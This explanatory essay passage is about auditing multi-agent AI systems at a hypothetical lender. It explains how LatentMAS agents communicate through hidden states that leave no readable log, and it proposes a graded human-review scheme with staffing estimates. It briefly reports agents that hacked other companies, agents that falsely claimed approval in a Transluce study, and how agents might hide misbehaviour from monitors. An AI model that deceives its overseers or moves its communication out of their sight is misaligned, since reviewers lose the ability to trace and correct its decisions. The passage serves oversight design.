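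LatentMAS reduces output tokens more consistently than it improves accuracy. On one set of easy science questions, a four-agent team using an 8-billion-parameter model got 99.1 per cent right with 2,085 output tokens when the agents wrote messages, and 98.8 per cent right with 490 tokens when they used LatentMAS. A single model working alone used 656 tokens, more than the LatentMAS team, and got 95.6 per cent right.

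This method leaves no messages between agents that a person can read. If the lender used it, no log would contain the words "annual income: 27,000". An auditor could still see the tax papers going in and the letter coming out, but would have no summary from the document reader to compare with its source.

With LatentMAS, however, the lender's mistake might never have happened, because the assessors would have received the document reader's whole working memory, including what it had stored about the tax papers, instead of one badly labelled figure. Summaries lose information, and Zou and colleagues designed LatentMAS partly to avoid that loss. The method could prevent some mistakes but make the rest much harder to trace.

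Saving or recomputing the agents' hidden states would not help much, because an auditor could not read them. Saved states also take up far more space than text. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a hidden state consists of 1,024 numbers. At two bytes each, that is about 500 times the size of a token of text, and the working memory that agents pass on is larger still because it contains numbers from every layer. The lender could avoid storing all this by saving the inputs and the exact model, then recomputing the states when it needed them.

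Investigators could partly translate the silent steps. A model's last step turns a hidden state into a score for every token, so an investigator could apply that step to each silent state and list the most likely word for each. A theorem by Zou and colleagues gives an estimate of how much this list would leave out. If models encode meaning in their hidden states in the particular, regular way the theorem assumes, a silent step can carry as much as 471 tokens of text in the largest model they tested. A complete transcript of 40 silent steps could then run to almost 19,000 tokens, while the list would contain 40 words. The assumption may overstate how much a step can carry, but a short translation would probably still be incomplete.

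An investigator could also copy the working memory into a model and ask it to describe the contents. The description would be fluent, but it would need to be tested for faithfulness like any other explanation by a model. Zou and colleagues conclude that the exchanges are "semantically meaningful", but the next agent can use an exchange even if it contains no statement that an auditor could check.

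The lender could still re-run the team with a different income in the tax papers and see whether the decision changed. Such tests would show which facts mattered to the result, but the lender would find it harder to tell which agent had mishandled them.

So far, the lender can keep such exchanges out of its system by using agents from different suppliers that communicate in text. That may change. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of this research, describes methods that connect different families of models, including one that learns a shared internal language without changing the models. The lender should therefore require text wherever one agent hands work to another. The added delay matters little, because an applicant who waits a day for the officer gains nothing from agents that finish a few minutes earlier. A trading firm could lose money by being four times slower. It might instead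 allow silent exchanges within a small group of agents whose result ordinary software can check, such as the price of a bond, and require text for everything that leaves the group.

### Whether transparency slows large systems

Some developers think transparency slows a system down more as it grows. Others argue that good records make growth possible because they help people find faults sooner.

The first view is right about human review, because two officers cannot read twice as many files when the number of agents doubles. Pilditch and colleagues also warn that reviewers' time cannot keep pace with the volume of transcripts. The speed of LatentMAS shows that the first view is right about some restrictions too. But it is mostly wrong about recording, which adds milliseconds to steps that take seconds and needs a few gigabytes of storage a day.

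Good evidence supports the second view too. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that when agents hacked other companies in recent incidents, they left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. In one OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was stopped after another two and a half hours. Bozoğlan and colleagues, by contrast, left the arguments of tool calls out of their log and so could not see the faults in their own server for ten days.

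Records also let an organization repair a fault across many decisions. Once the lender understands the mistake about the nine months, a program can search a month's 300,000 decisions for income figures without a stated period. Without records, the lender would have to ask every applicant for their papers again or leave most of the mistakes uncorrected.

This advantage exists only if somebody looks at the records and the agents can't falsify them. Rein attributes the recent successes partly to today's agents still being fairly bad at hiding what they do. In Transluce's study, the agents that falsely claimed approval would have deceived anyone who relied on their word, but a record from the reviewing agent would have exposed them.

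On balance, the lender should keep fuller records and grow only as far as people can review the agents' work. If it cannot staff the reviews that 10,000 applications a day require, it should process fewer applications or give the agents less to decide.

### A graded scheme for the lender

The amount of review should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to undo. The lender could use five grades:

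| Grade | Cases | What to record | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Reminders and requests for missing documents | Every tool call with its arguments, result and versions | Software counts errors, and people check a few cases each month |
| Standard | Approved loans | All messages, tool calls and input contexts, with repeats stored once | Software checks the rules, a model screens every case, and people review a random 1 per cent of all decisions |
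| High | Refusals | The same, plus what the officer had on screen | A second agent rereads the decisive figures, and an officer compares them with the tax papers before the letter goes out |
| Raised | Cases with a warning sign, such as less than a year of earnings or a flag from the screening model | The same, plus everything needed for a re-run | A second person examines the evidence |
| Disputed | Complaints and known failures | The same, with deletion suspended | An investigator reads the whole file and reruns the decision |

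The random sample has to include approved loans because borrowers rarely complain about mistaken approvals. Someone who receives a loan she cannot afford may not discover the problem until she misses a payment.

The lender can check whether it has enough staff before adopting the scheme. Suppose each random or raised review takes 15 minutes, the screening model flags 216 cases, another 100 have other warning signs, and ten people complain each day.

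| Review | Cases a day | Time per case | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 3,000 | 5 minutes | 250 |
| Random sample | 100 | 15 minutes | 25 |
| Raised cases | 316 | 15 minutes | 79 |
| Complaints | 10 | 6 hours | 60 |
| Total | | | 414 |

This takes about 52 people, or two and a half minutes per application. Most of that time goes into refusals. A better screen that let officers compare the figures in three minutes instead of five would save 100 hours a day, nearly as much as the random sample and the raised cases take together.

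The lender should also write down what moves a case or a whole group to a higher grade. When it replaces an agent's model, for example, it could move every affected decision up a grade until people have reviewed 300 of them, chosen at random, without finding a mistake. The error rate would then probably be below 1 per cent, provided the reviewers can recognise mistakes. If the random sample reveals a new kind of mistake, the lender should add a warning sign for it and search its older records for the same pattern.

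Agents leave the same full record of their own work for every case graded standard or higher, because a case's grade can change long after the decision. A loan that looked routine in December may be disputed two years later, and the investigator will then need the input contexts from the day the agents approved it.
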